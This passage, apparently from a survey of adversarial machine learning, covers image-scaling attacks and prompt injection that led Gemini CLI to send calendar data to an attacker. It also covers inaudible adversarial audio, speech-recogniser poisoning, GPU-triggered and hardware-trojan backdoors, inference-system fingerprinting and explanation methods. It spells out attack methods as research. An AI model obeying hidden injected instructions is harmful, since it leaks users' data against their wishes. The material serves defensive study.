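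The frequency methods lost their advantage against an adaptive attacker. Weakening the spectrum at the expected positions reduced the peak spectrum method's accuracy on small triggers from 87% to 49%, and the backdoor worked as often as before. Adding false peaks reduced the peak distance method's accuracy to about 50% when the attacker replaced the whole image, and nearly 98% of these attacks still produced the desired class. The altered pictures lost some brightness and contrast, but their content remained recognisable.

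Quiring and colleagues expect the pixel approach to be harder to evade, since the attacker would have to defeat the median filter. They based this on the filter's earlier results and did not run new attacks. They did not rule out a weakness with small triggers, because an attacker might spread a trigger over several parts of the picture. They recommend combining both approaches with a defence that prevents the attack.

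### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

Newer models can often accept pictures of different sizes, but the products built around them may still shrink large uploads. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used this shrinking for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input and the model treats it as an instruction. Its post *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes pictures with text that becomes readable only after downscaling. The text lies in dark areas of the large picture, where small differences in brightness are hard to see.

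The most serious demonstration targeted Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the assistant followed the hidden text and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The attack required the user to upload the attacker's picture and the attacker to know how the product scaled images, which the researchers worked out from its responses to test patterns. The assistant also needed access to the calendar, here through the automation service Zapier, and permission to act without asking. The program showed no preview of the scaled picture. The researchers also got hidden text through to Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, another company's assistant. Vertex AI Studio showed users the large picture while the model processed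 the small one.

Google acknowledged the research but did not consider this a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the user must first switch off a safeguard. According to Trail of Bits, the permission to act without asking came from the default configuration for the Zapier connection. Google and Trail of Bits were referring to different defaults, and a user who follows the standard steps for connecting a tool may switch off the safeguard without realising it. The case was a demonstration by researchers and does not show that criminals use the method.

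Others have since developed the attack further. *Chameleon* (2025) uses the target model's responses to improve the hidden prompt step by step. It reports a success rate of 84.5% across different scaling ratios, compared with an average of 32.1% for static attacks. The paper calls its method adaptive because it reacts to the model's responses, not because it was designed to get around a known defence. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) applies a stricter test to models that process both images and text, and to agents that use websites. It counts an attack only if the model's response shows no trace of the instruction at the picture's original size but does after scaling. This excludes text that is merely small or faint and that the model could have read without scaling.

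Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable scaling algorithm, whereas Quiring and colleagues at Braunschweig recommended area scaling in 2020 wherever its blurring does no harm. The company instead recommends not scaling images at all and limiting the size of uploads. Where scaling is necessary, it recommends showing users a preview of exactly what the model receives. Its most important recommendation is that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

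The disagreement is partly about what a defence should achieve. Area scaling and the median filter are meant to make the small picture match the large one. They do not protect against an instruction that is visible in the picture, or in a corner of a long document that the user never reads. A confirmation step covers these cases too, but only if users read what they approve. Trail of Bits reports no tests of its attack against area scaling or the median filter, and the Braunschweig experiments used photographs of objects, not text on a dark background. Text can remain readable at low contrast, so an attacker may need smaller changes than those that revealed the attacks in 2020.

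## Adversarial audio hidden below the threshold of hearing

Like image-scaling attacks, attacks on speech recognition can exploit what people don't perceive. Speech recognisers process parts of a recording that people can't hear, so an attacker could hide a command for a voice assistant in those parts of a song or television advertisement. Amazon's devices have already reacted to ordinary spoken purchase commands in commercials.

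*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes such an attack, developed at Ruhr University Bochum and presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2019. It targeted Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit. The researchers also partly reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi too.

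### How Kaldi turns sound into text

Kaldi processes a recording in several stages:

1. **Spectrum:** It cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, for example 20 milliseconds long. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of each frequency in each frame, and Kaldi takes the logarithm of these strengths.
2. **Neural network:** For each frame, a network estimates the probabilities of many small units of speech, called states. A state is typically part of a speech sound in a particular context.
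3. **Hidden Markov model:** This model describes which states can follow one another and which sequences of states form words. It is "hidden" because the system observes only the sound and has to infer the states.
4. **Decoder:** A search algorithm combines the network's probabilities with the hidden Markov model and a model of likely word sequences. It outputs the words on the most probable path.

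Many state sequences decode to the same text. Suppose the word "no" consists of the states 1, 2 and 3. Over six frames, a speaker may produce 1-1-2-2-3-3 or, with a longer vowel, 1-2-2-2-2-3, and the decoder recognises "no" in both cases. An attacker can therefore choose the sequence that requires the least change to the recording.

### How a loud sound hides a quiet one

The hearing threshold, the lowest level at which a person can hear a sound, depends on the sound's frequency. A loud tone raises the threshold for nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. Masking starts slightly before the tone and lasts for a few hundred milliseconds after it. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners are unlikely to hear.

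The decibel (dB) scale for sound levels is logarithmic: 20 dB more means ten times the amplitude, and 6 dB more means about twice the amplitude. Suppose a recording contains a 60 dB tone at 1,000 hertz, which raises the hearing threshold at 1,100 hertz to 40 dB but leaves it at 6 dB at 5,000 hertz (the thresholds are invented). An attacker wants to add a 46 dB sound. At 1,100 hertz, the sound is 6 dB above the threshold, so halving its amplitude is enough to hide it. At 5,000 hertz, it is 40 dB above the threshold, so the attacker would have to reduce its amplitude to a hundredth.

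### The attack on Kaldi

The white-box attacker chooses the exact text the recogniser should output and feeds it the altered file directly. The attack begins with forced alignment, an algorithm that developers normally use to match training recordings to their transcripts. Here it matches the original recording to the attacker's text and finds the sequence of states that best fits the sound. If no alignment exists, the attack divides the recording equally among the states.

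The attack then changes the recording step by step until the network produces this sequence. The attacker follows the gradient back through the network and the spectrum calculation to the individual sound samples.

The hearing thresholds limit each step. Let H be the threshold at a given moment and frequency, and D the level of the change made so far, both in decibels. The remaining room is

R = H − D + λ,

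where λ is a margin by which the attacker is willing to exceed the threshold. The attack sets negative values of R to zero, rescales all values to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by the result. It also multiplies the gradient by the rescaled threshold H, which favours places where the original sound masks a lot.

In the example, suppose the change has reached 30 dB at 1,100 hertz and 16 dB at 5,000 hertz. With λ = 0, R is 10 at the lower frequency and −10 at the higher one, so the next step changes only the lower frequency. With λ = 20, R is 30 at the lower frequency and 10 at the higher one. If R ranges from 0 to 40 over the whole recording, the first scaling factor is 0.75 at the lower frequency and 0.25 at the higher one.

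Schönherr and colleagues measured success with the word error rate, which is the number of missing, added and wrong words divided by the number of words in the attacker's intended text. If the attacker wants "unlock the front door" and the recogniser outputs "unlock front doors", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is 50%. Only a rate of 0% counts as a successful attack. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words, for example because it still transcribes the original speech.

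The table shows the results for speech recordings after 500 steps. The last column is the paper's measure of audible noise.

| Margin λ | Word error rate | Audible noise |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing thresholds | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

Some noise remains even with a margin of zero, because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies. Forced alignment reduced both the error rate and the audible noise. Without it, the error rate at a margin of 20 dB was 64% and the audible noise was 7.0 dB.

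The paper's headline success rate of 98% comes from another experiment, which used 100 random pairs of recordings and target texts and up to 5,000 steps. This rate is for speech with a margin of 40 dB, which allows changes of up to a hundred times the amplitude of the hearing threshold. With stricter margins, the attack still succeeded in at least 91 of 100 cases, but it needed more steps, and each step can add noise. Running 500 steps on a ten-second recording took less than two minutes.

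In the first listening test, 22 people typed what they heard. They made almost the same proportion of errors on original recordings (12.59%) as on altered ones (12.61%), and nobody understood a hidden command. In the second test, listeners compared several versions of a recording and rated their quality. They preferred the attacks that used hearing thresholds to those that didn't, but usually rated the original higher than both. The added noise was therefore often audible in a direct comparison, though a victim would not normally have the original.

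### What changes when the sound crosses a room

A loudspeaker and a room alter the sound before it reaches a microphone. Walls and furniture reflect it, so the microphone records many delayed and weakened copies on top of the direct sound. The room impulse response h describes these copies, and the recorded signal is the convolution of the original x with h:

x_h(n) = Σ x(m) · h(n − m), summed over all earlier samples m and the current one.

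For example, in a room with a single echo that arrives two samples later at half the strength, the perturbation (1, 0, −1, 0) reaches the microphone as (1, 0, −0.5, 0, −0.5). The echo halves one of the attacker's values and adds a fifth, so a perturbation that works only with its exact values will fail.

The attacker rarely knows the exact impulse response, which depends on the room, its contents and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, therefore optimised the recording for many simulated rooms. They drew ten values at random: three for the room's dimensions, three each for the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and one for the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 dB. After every ten steps, the attack switched to a new room. The goal is to maximise the average probability of the target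 text over all rooms:

maximise E_h[P(target text | x * h)].

The researchers calculated 20 examples for each setting, discarded those too distorted to play, and played the others five times in real rooms. The table shows results for speech with the longest simulated echoes.

| Setting | Word error rate | Fully successful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, reverberation time 0.42 s | 33% | 2 of 20 |
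| Laboratory, reverberation time 0.65 s | 69% | 2 of 20 |
| Laboratory, 0.42 s, with hearing thresholds | 70% | 2 of 20 |
| Lecture room | 40% | 2 of 20 |
| Office | 74% | 1 of 20 |
| Office, loudspeaker outside the open door | 83% | 1 of 20 |

Most examples failed, but an attacker needs only one that works and can calculate a batch in advance. Calculating a ten-second recording took about 80 minutes with short simulated echoes and four times as long with the longest ones.

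Schönherr and colleagues also optimised the attack for the particular laboratory and concluded that the general version was clearly better. The general version had lower word error rates for speech, music and birdsong, but each version produced six fully successful examples. Five of the general version's six used speech, while the adapted version had two with each kind of sound. The experiment shows that an attacker does not need to know the room, but not that knowing it is a disadvantage.

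The added noise was much more audible in *Imperio* than in the earlier attack. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the original audio with that of the added noise in short segments, so a higher value means less noise. In the laboratory tests, it was 3.2 dB without hearing thresholds, meaning the original had only about twice the energy of the noise, and 5.5 dB with them. Files in the earlier attack had reached 18 to 22 dB on a related measure for whole recordings. Listeners would hear unstructured noise in the *Imperio* recordings, but not the hidden command.

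### Removing what people cannot hear

An attacker could not hide commands in inaudible sound if the speech recogniser ignored it. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a version of Kaldi on this principle. They aimed to make every attack noticeable rather than to prevent adversarial examples altogether, because an attacker with full control of the input can always replace it with the spoken command.

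Dompteur (French for "tamer") uses two filters. The first removes every sound component whose level is at or below H + Φ, where H is again the hearing threshold. With Φ = 0, it removes only what people can't hear. A higher Φ also removes quiet but audible sound. The second filter removes frequencies below 200 and above 7,000 hertz, which contribute little to speech. The researchers then trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered recordings so that it would learn to work without the removed parts.

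Unmodified Kaldi used inaudible sound. Its word error rate on normal speech rose from 5.9% to 8.7% when the researchers filtered the recordings. Dompteur's error rate was 6.1% at Φ = 0 and 7.8% at Φ = 14.

The original hidden attack failed completely against Dompteur because it put its changes where the filter removes them. The researchers therefore built an adaptive attacker who includes both filters in the gradient calculation. This attacker tried to turn 50 recordings into "send secret financial report", using four step sizes, and kept the least noisy successful result.

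| System under attack | Successful examples | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, with hearing thresholds | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Kaldi, without hearing thresholds | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that an attacker must add 24.33 dB more noise on average to fool Dompteur. This is the difference between the hidden attack on Kaldi and the attack on Dompteur at Φ = 12, where only two examples succeeded. In these two, the noise had about 36 times the energy of the speech. At Φ = 0, where the filter removes only inaudible sound, the adaptive attacker succeeded every time with about 5 dB more noise. Most of the protection therefore comes from also removing sound that people can hear, which also causes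 more errors on normal speech.

In an online listening test with 355 participants, people could clearly tell the attacks on Dompteur from the original recordings and from attacks on Kaldi. They heard noise but not the hidden command, and a listener may blame a crackling recording on a bad loudspeaker. Making the command audible remained a goal for future work.

A stronger adaptive attack may also be possible. The gradient is zero for every component that the filter removes, so it doesn't steer the attack towards making such a component loud enough to pass. An attacker who replaced the filter's hard cut-off with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient might find quieter examples, or some that work at Φ = 14. The researchers noted that other recordings and target texts might still work at that setting.

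### Poisoning a speech recogniser

In *VenoMave*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), working in Bochum and at the University of California, Santa Barbara, presented what they describe as the first poisoning attack on speech recognition. The attacker chooses one recording, for example of the digits "382", and tries to make the trained system transcribe it as "392" without altering the recording itself. The attack has no trigger, so other recordings of an eight should still be recognised correctly.

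The attack first selects a likely sequence of states for "nine" and assigns one to each frame of the spoken eight. For every pair of original and desired states, it then picks training frames that already have the desired label and alters their sound. The aim is to make the average of their features match the features of the target frame x_t:

(1/P) · Σ f(x_p) ≈ f(x_t), summed over the P poisoned frames.

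Here f stands for all layers of the network except the last, which is a linear classifier. If this last layer assigns all poisoned frames to "nine", it must also assign their average to "nine". For instance, if three poisoned frames have scores of 1, 2 and 6 in favour of "nine" over "eight", their average has a score of 3.

Training from scratch changes f, so the attacker cannot rely on poison calculated once. The attacker therefore trains eight substitute networks on the poisoned data, adjusts the poison to work on all of them, and repeats this with newly trained networks.

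In tests with 30 recordings of single digits, the attack succeeded 26 times (87%). It altered 25 seconds of sound on average, or 0.17% of the training data. The success rate was the same when the victim used a different network and, except for the poisoned recordings, training data from other speakers. In simulated rooms, the rate fell to between 33% and 73%. For a second data set with 35 words, the paper gives a success rate of 80%, but its list of individual attempts shows 11 successes out of 15, or 73%.

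Masking was less useful here. Using hearing thresholds with a margin of 30 dB reduced the success rate on digits from 87% to 43%, and with a margin of 20 dB the attack never worked. In a listening test with 23 people, transcriptions of poisoned recordings matched the original label in 87% of cases without the thresholds and 85% with them. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore concede that some of the poison lacks the correct label that clean-label poisoning requires. Someone who listened to the training data might notice these recordings, but checking large data sets this way is impractical.

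### Newer recognisers and audio language models

Many newer recognisers are end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sound into text without a separate hidden Markov model. Masking also works against these. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked Google's end-to-end system Lingvo. They first found a small change that produced the target sentence, then reshaped it to fit under the masking threshold. All their targeted attacks succeeded, and a study with human listeners supported the claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Forced alignment, though useful for Kaldi, is therefore not essential to the method. Their over-the-air attacks worked only in simulated rooms.

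Researchers still use the Bochum method. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies psychoacoustic hiding, with margins from 0 to 40 dB, to systems that remove noise from speech. The attacker tries to make the system output a different sentence from the one spoken. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) studies attacks played through a loudspeaker against a newer type of network.

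The Bochum attacker had to know the whole model, while some newer attacks need less. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes recordings that were optimised against a small version of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper but also caused errors in a smaller and a larger version, and in recognisers based on two other networks, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. The attack changes features of the speech and then synthesises a new recording from them, so it doesn't have to hide a separate layer of noise. The paper measures how many transcription errors the recordings cause, and causing errors is easier than making a recogniser output a chosen sentence.

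Audio language models, which answer questions about a recording or follow spoken instructions, usually combine a sound encoder with a language model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attacked the encoder of Qwen2-Audio without access to the language model behind it. They report that a single perturbation worked across different recordings and speakers and steered the model towards outputs the attacker chose. The Bochum attacks required a new calculation for each recording. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) also targets Qwen2-Audio, but limits the noise by its maximum amplitude instead of by masking.

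Inaudibility has become less important in some of this work. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) examines components that convert speech into the discrete units a language model can process. Its attack uses masking, but the stated goal is to keep the recording usable rather than to make the change imperceptible. Listeners gave the altered recordings an average quality score of 3.01, just above 3, which the paper treats as acceptable.

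Defences are harder to transfer than attacks. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies sounds that make Whisper stop transcribing early by triggering its signal for the end of the text. It suggests that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, may be an effective defence. The Dompteur experiments give reason for caution, because the adaptive attacker still succeeded in 18 of 20 cases when the only defence was a filter that kept frequencies between 300 and 5,000 hertz. The attacker moved the changes into that range.

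Dompteur's stronger filter required retraining the recogniser from scratch. This was manageable with about 81 hours of speech, but would take far more computation for a model such as Whisper. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggested that adapting an existing model might require less computation, but did not test this. Retraining also limits VenoMave, whose attacker had to retrain eight networks in every round. The attack took more than three hours on average, even though the digit recogniser had only about 100,000 parameters.

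## Attacks through numerical libraries and hardware

A trained model consists of numbers and instructions for combining them, but software libraries and chips do the arithmetic. The results often differ slightly from one machine to another, although most users assume they are the same. Researchers in Berlin have studied how attackers could exploit these differences. With colleagues in Bochum, they have also built a backdoor into a chip design for running neural networks.

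### Why two machines can disagree

Neural networks mostly calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, about seven decimal digits in the 32-bit format. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size. The next 32-bit number after 1 is about 1.0000001, while the next after 10,000,000 is 10,000,001. Each of these gaps is called one unit in the last place (ULP). When a result falls into a gap, the computer rounds it to the nearest available number.

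Because the computer rounds after every step, the order of addition can affect the result. Take the numbers 10,000,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding them from left to right gives 10,000,000.4, which the computer rounds to 10,000,000, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which is large enough to round the total up:

(10,000,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 10,000,000

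10,000,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 10,000,001

Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in neural networks, consists of many long sums. BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), the standard for linear algebra libraries, specifies what a library must calculate but not the order of the steps. Libraries split the matrices into blocks that suit the chip, so they group the additions differently.

The order can also differ between models of GPU, the type of processor that runs most large networks. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two Nvidia GPUs add up 10,000 products of 0.01 × 0.01. The sum should be exactly 1, but the A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905.

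Differences this small change a decision only if two classes have almost equal scores. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed that the order of addition on a GPU can by itself cause a model to misclassify unaltered inputs near the decision boundary. An attacker has to produce these otherwise accidental errors on purpose.

### Chimera examples

In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) constructed inputs, called Chimera examples, that the same model classifies differently depending on its linear algebra library, or backend. For example, a model might classify a picture as a truck when it uses Intel's library and as a bird when it uses Nvidia's.

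The white-box attacker also knows which libraries are in use and can run the model with each of them. Rounding differences have no gradient to follow, so the attacker cannot optimise them directly. The attack first moves a picture close to the decision boundary using one library. It then assigns each library a different target class and changes the picture step by step according to the average gradient:

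δ = (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(fᵢ(q(x)), yᵢ), summed over the n libraries.

Here ℓ measures how far fᵢ, the output with library i, is from its target class yᵢ. The conflicting targets keep the picture near the boundary. The search ends when the predictions differ or after 3,000 steps.

The function q rounds the picture to valid 8-bit brightness values, which makes the task much harder because the attacker cannot adjust the input by just a few ULP. For brightness values between 0.5 and 1, one 8-bit step is about 66,000 ULP.

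Möller and colleagues tested the libraries OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL and Apple Accelerate on ordinary processors (CPUs), and cuBLAS on an Nvidia GPU. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for a pair of libraries.

| Pictures | Two CPU libraries | cuBLAS and a CPU library |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion items (FMNIST) | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | 27–44% | 100% |

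The researchers attribute the high rates with cuBLAS to convolutions, which the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks use but the fashion-item network does not. All the CPU libraries appeared to share the same convolution code, while the GPU used its own. Comparisons between cuBLAS and the CPU libraries also involve different hardware, so the rates do not measure the effect of the library alone.

Ordinary adversarial examples rarely work as Chimera examples. An established attack that looks for the smallest change to an image produced no Chimera examples between CPU libraries on CIFAR-10, and succeeded in 1.8% of cases with cuBLAS. The regions where two libraries disagree are tiny. Between CPU libraries, they rarely extend more than 100 ULP from the example, although some reached 100,000 ULP with cuBLAS.

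The proposed defence adds noise slightly larger than these regions to every input. It computes the noise from the input and a secret key, so the same input always gets the same answer, but an attacker without the key cannot predict the noise. Möller and colleagues tested this against an adaptive attacker who knew everything except the key and practised with a key of their own. The success rate fell to 0.69% for CPU libraries on CIFAR-10 and to zero in the other tests, with no loss of accuracy. The attacker did not refine examples by querying the protected model, so the test does not show how well the defence withstands repeated attempts. Rieck told BIFOLD that the weakness itself would be hard to eliminate.

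An attacker with this much knowledge could also compute an ordinary adversarial example that misleads the model with every library. A Chimera example is mainly useful if the attacker needs the predictions to differ between libraries, for instance so that investigators who repeat the classification on another machine find nothing wrong.

### Backdoors that depend on the GPU

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* describes an attack that manipulates the model instead of the input. The victim uses different GPUs, perhaps a small one for development and a faster one for production. The attacker knows which GPUs these are and can alter the model beforehand, for example as its provider or by uploading it to the public platform Hugging Face. The altered model misclassifies a chosen picture on one GPU but not on another, and classifies other pictures normally. Because the GPU triggers the error, the attacker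 doesn't need to add a trigger to the picture.

The construction has two steps. First, the attacker adjusts the weights until the two highest scores for the chosen picture are almost equal. The quantity to minimise is

L = α · L_diff + β · L_class + γ · L_reg.

L_diff is the gap between the two scores, L_class penalises a change in the predicted class, and L_reg penalises large changes to the weights. The factors α, β and γ set the importance of each term.

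The second step looks for small modifications to the model that make rounding differences change its output. One method reorders the neurons in a layer and adjusts the next layer to match. In exact arithmetic this would change nothing, but the GPU now adds the same terms in a different order, as in the example with three numbers. The other method flips five bits in the weights. The attack tries 256 modified models per round, for up to six rounds, and discards any that retain less than 95% of the original performance.

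Möller and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer) on five Nvidia platforms, with 100 randomly chosen pictures for each pair of platforms. With 32-bit numbers, the average success rate for each platform was between 94% and 100%, except that ResNet gave identical results on an ordinary A100 and on an A100 partitioned by virtualisation software, so the attack had no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Singling out one platform from all the others worked in 64% to 99% of cases. The attack succeeded more than half the time when it targeted up to four pictures at once, but it became ineffective with more.

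Simple changes to the deployment did not reliably remove the backdoors. Processing pictures in batches of a different size stopped almost all backdoors in some set-ups and almost none in others. Switching part of the calculation to 16-bit numbers left 10% to 25% of them working. A single step of additional training on clean data was more effective, leaving 6% working in the vision transformer and less than 1% in the other two networks. However, the researchers tested these defences on finished backdoors, and an attacker who expects additional training might prepare for it.

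The backdoors also stopped working when noise in the picture was well above 1,000 ULP. One step of 8-bit brightness is far larger than that, so recompressing the picture would probably disable the backdoors. The attack is therefore better suited to a service that accepts uploaded files than to a camera in a car.

### A backdoor inside the chip

In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues placed a backdoor in an accelerator, a processor designed to run neural networks quickly. The attack does not rely on rounding, because the accelerator replaces a few of the model's weights as it loads them. The stored model remains unchanged. The work was a collaboration between Rieck's group and the Max Planck Institute in Bochum.

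The attacker needs access twice. First, during design or manufacture, the designer, a supplier or the factory adds a hardware trojan, which is a hidden malicious circuit. The model often does not exist yet, so the trojan has to be programmable. Later, the attacker gains access to a finished device, such as a car in a workshop, extracts the model and loads the replacement weights into the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and multinational corporations.

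An accelerator has little memory, so the backdoor must change as few weights as possible. In the researchers' example, the network should classify a stop sign with a trigger pattern as a right-of-way sign. The attacker chooses a neuron that the trigger can strongly influence and then adjusts only the network's last layer. The adjustment minimises the classification error on pictures with and without the trigger, plus a penalty λ‖δ‖ on the weight changes δ.

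Penalising the number of changed weights gave a backdoor with only two changes, but both were large. Large changes are a problem because accelerators often store weights as 8-bit numbers, which divide the range between the smallest and largest weight into 255 steps. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.5 is at step 191, but if one altered weight raises the maximum to 3, it is at step 96. After this conversion, 43,739 weights differed from the original. Penalising the total size of the changes instead gave a backdoor with seven changed weights, both before and after the conversion.

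The researchers tested the attack on a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running on a reconfigurable chip, using a VGG-16 network trained to recognise German traffic signs. The trojan compares the memory address of incoming weights with a stored list and substitutes the malicious weights when there is a match. With 30 changed weights and a trigger covering 6.25% of the picture, the backdoor worked in 78% of cases. Changing more weights raised the rate to 83% at most. Accuracy stayed at about 94%, the same as for the 8-bit model without a backdoor. The trojan enlarged the circuit by less than 1% and did not slow it down.

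The researchers loaded the malicious weights through an ordinary update of the reconfigurable chip. The same attack on a chip that cannot be reconfigured would need a hidden programming interface, which they did not build.

An operator could counter the attack by changing the order in which the weights reach the accelerator, so that the trojan no longer replaces the intended ones, but this would not reveal the trojan. Finding it would require reconstructing the circuit, which for a fixed chip means photographing it layer by layer under an electron microscope. Warnecke and colleagues consider this impractical for routine checks.

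*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) splits a backdoor between the model and the hardware. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the software half changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. Without the manipulated hardware, the model still correctly classifies pictures that contain the trigger, and it passes backdoor scans.

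### What a model audit would miss

An ordinary audit might compare the model file with a published checksum, measure the model's accuracy and scan it for backdoors. None of these checks would reveal a Chimera example, because the model is intact and a normal test set is very unlikely to contain such an input. A checksum would not expose a hardware-triggered backdoor if the publisher manipulated the model, and the loss of accuracy is too small to stand out. A scan for a trigger pattern would also find nothing, because the backdoor affects only particular pictures. The trojan in *Evil from Within* leaves the model file unchanged, and accuracy on the manipulated accelerator is normal unless the trigger appears.

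A better check is to run the same inputs on two platforms and compare the outputs. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing the accelerator with a software version of the model. An auditor's test images would probably not activate any of these attacks, so an operator would have to rerun real inputs from production. Even then, a mismatch could be a harmless rounding error, and it would not reveal the trigger.

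### Identifying the system behind a chatbot

To exploit rounding differences, an attacker has to know which libraries and GPUs the victim uses. Operators rarely treat this information as secret, and a language model's answers can also reveal it. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) identified three components of the system that runs a model. The inference engine manages requests and memory, the attention backend relates the words of a text to one another, and the GPU does the arithmetic.

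The attacker can only send prompts and read the replies, but already knows the model and its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The attacker also needs reference systems with the same candidate components. Four kinds of prompt bring out the differences:

- **Rare words:** the model has to repeat an unusual string of characters.
- **Yes-or-no questions:** a nearly undecided model may answer differently on different systems.
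- **Long texts:** the model has to find a number in a text so long that the system processes it in parts.
- **Repetition:** the model has to repeat a sentence 100 times, and the attacker counts how often it does so.

For instance, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "yes" was 38% on one system and 56% on another. The models in the study used 16-bit numbers, which are spaced farther apart than 32-bit numbers.

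Wimbauer and colleagues tested three small open models on 30 combinations of four engines, six attention backends and three Nvidia GPUs. The table shows the average identification accuracy. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
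| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

The perfect result at temperature zero came from an easy test, because the classifier had already seen the answers of all 30 systems and only had to recognise them. When the tested systems processed requests in larger batches than those in the training data, accuracy fell to between 68% and 99%, depending on the model and component. When the temperature differed from the one used in training, accuracy fell to between 30% and 49%, which is close to guessing for the GPU.

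At temperature zero, as few as 113 prompts were enough. At higher temperatures, accuracy levelled off after 10 to 20 repetitions of each prompt, so 113 prompts would require 1,130 to 2,260 queries. An earlier method, in Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, needed the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which many chat services do not reveal.

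An attacker could use a fingerprint to choose which known security flaw in the engine to exploit. Customers could also use one to check whether a provider runs the GPU it advertises. Neither use works well for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because outsiders cannot build reference copies of their private systems. Wimbauer and colleagues consider limits on the number of prompts the easiest defence to introduce, although an attacker can get around them by using several accounts. Adding noise to the model would hide the differences but change some of the answers.

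## Testing and manipulating explanations of neural networks

An auditor who finds no backdoor by scanning a model can still examine which parts of the input led to individual decisions. Drebin can list the features with the largest weights, but in a neural network the effect of one feature depends on the others. Explanation methods for neural networks compute a relevance explanation, a score for each input feature that indicates how much it contributed to the prediction. Attackers can falsify these explanations by changing the input or the model.

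### Gradients, relevance propagation and local surrogates

The toy malware detector can illustrate the main methods. Its score is g = 3v₁ − 4v₂ − 3, where v₁ is the number of message calls and v₂ is the number of menus, so an app with four message calls and one menu scores 5.

The simplest explanation is the gradient, rᵢ = ∂g/∂xᵢ, which is (3, −4) for every app. It describes the effect of one more call or menu. Multiplying it by the feature values gives (12, −4), the amounts that the four calls and the menu add to the score. Ranked by absolute value, the menu comes first in the gradient, but the calls come first after the multiplication.

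In a network, the gradient changes from point to point. Suppose the score rises by 5 with the first message call and then stays level. At four calls the gradient is zero, although the calls caused the alarm. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a vector of zeros, to the input:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

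This gives the calls their full 5 points.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network. At each neuron, it divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same in every layer. In the toy detector, the contributions 12 and −4 sum to 8 (the basic rule ignores the constant −3). LRP therefore splits the score of 5 into 12/8 · 5 = 7.5 for the calls and −4/8 · 5 = −2.5 for the menu.

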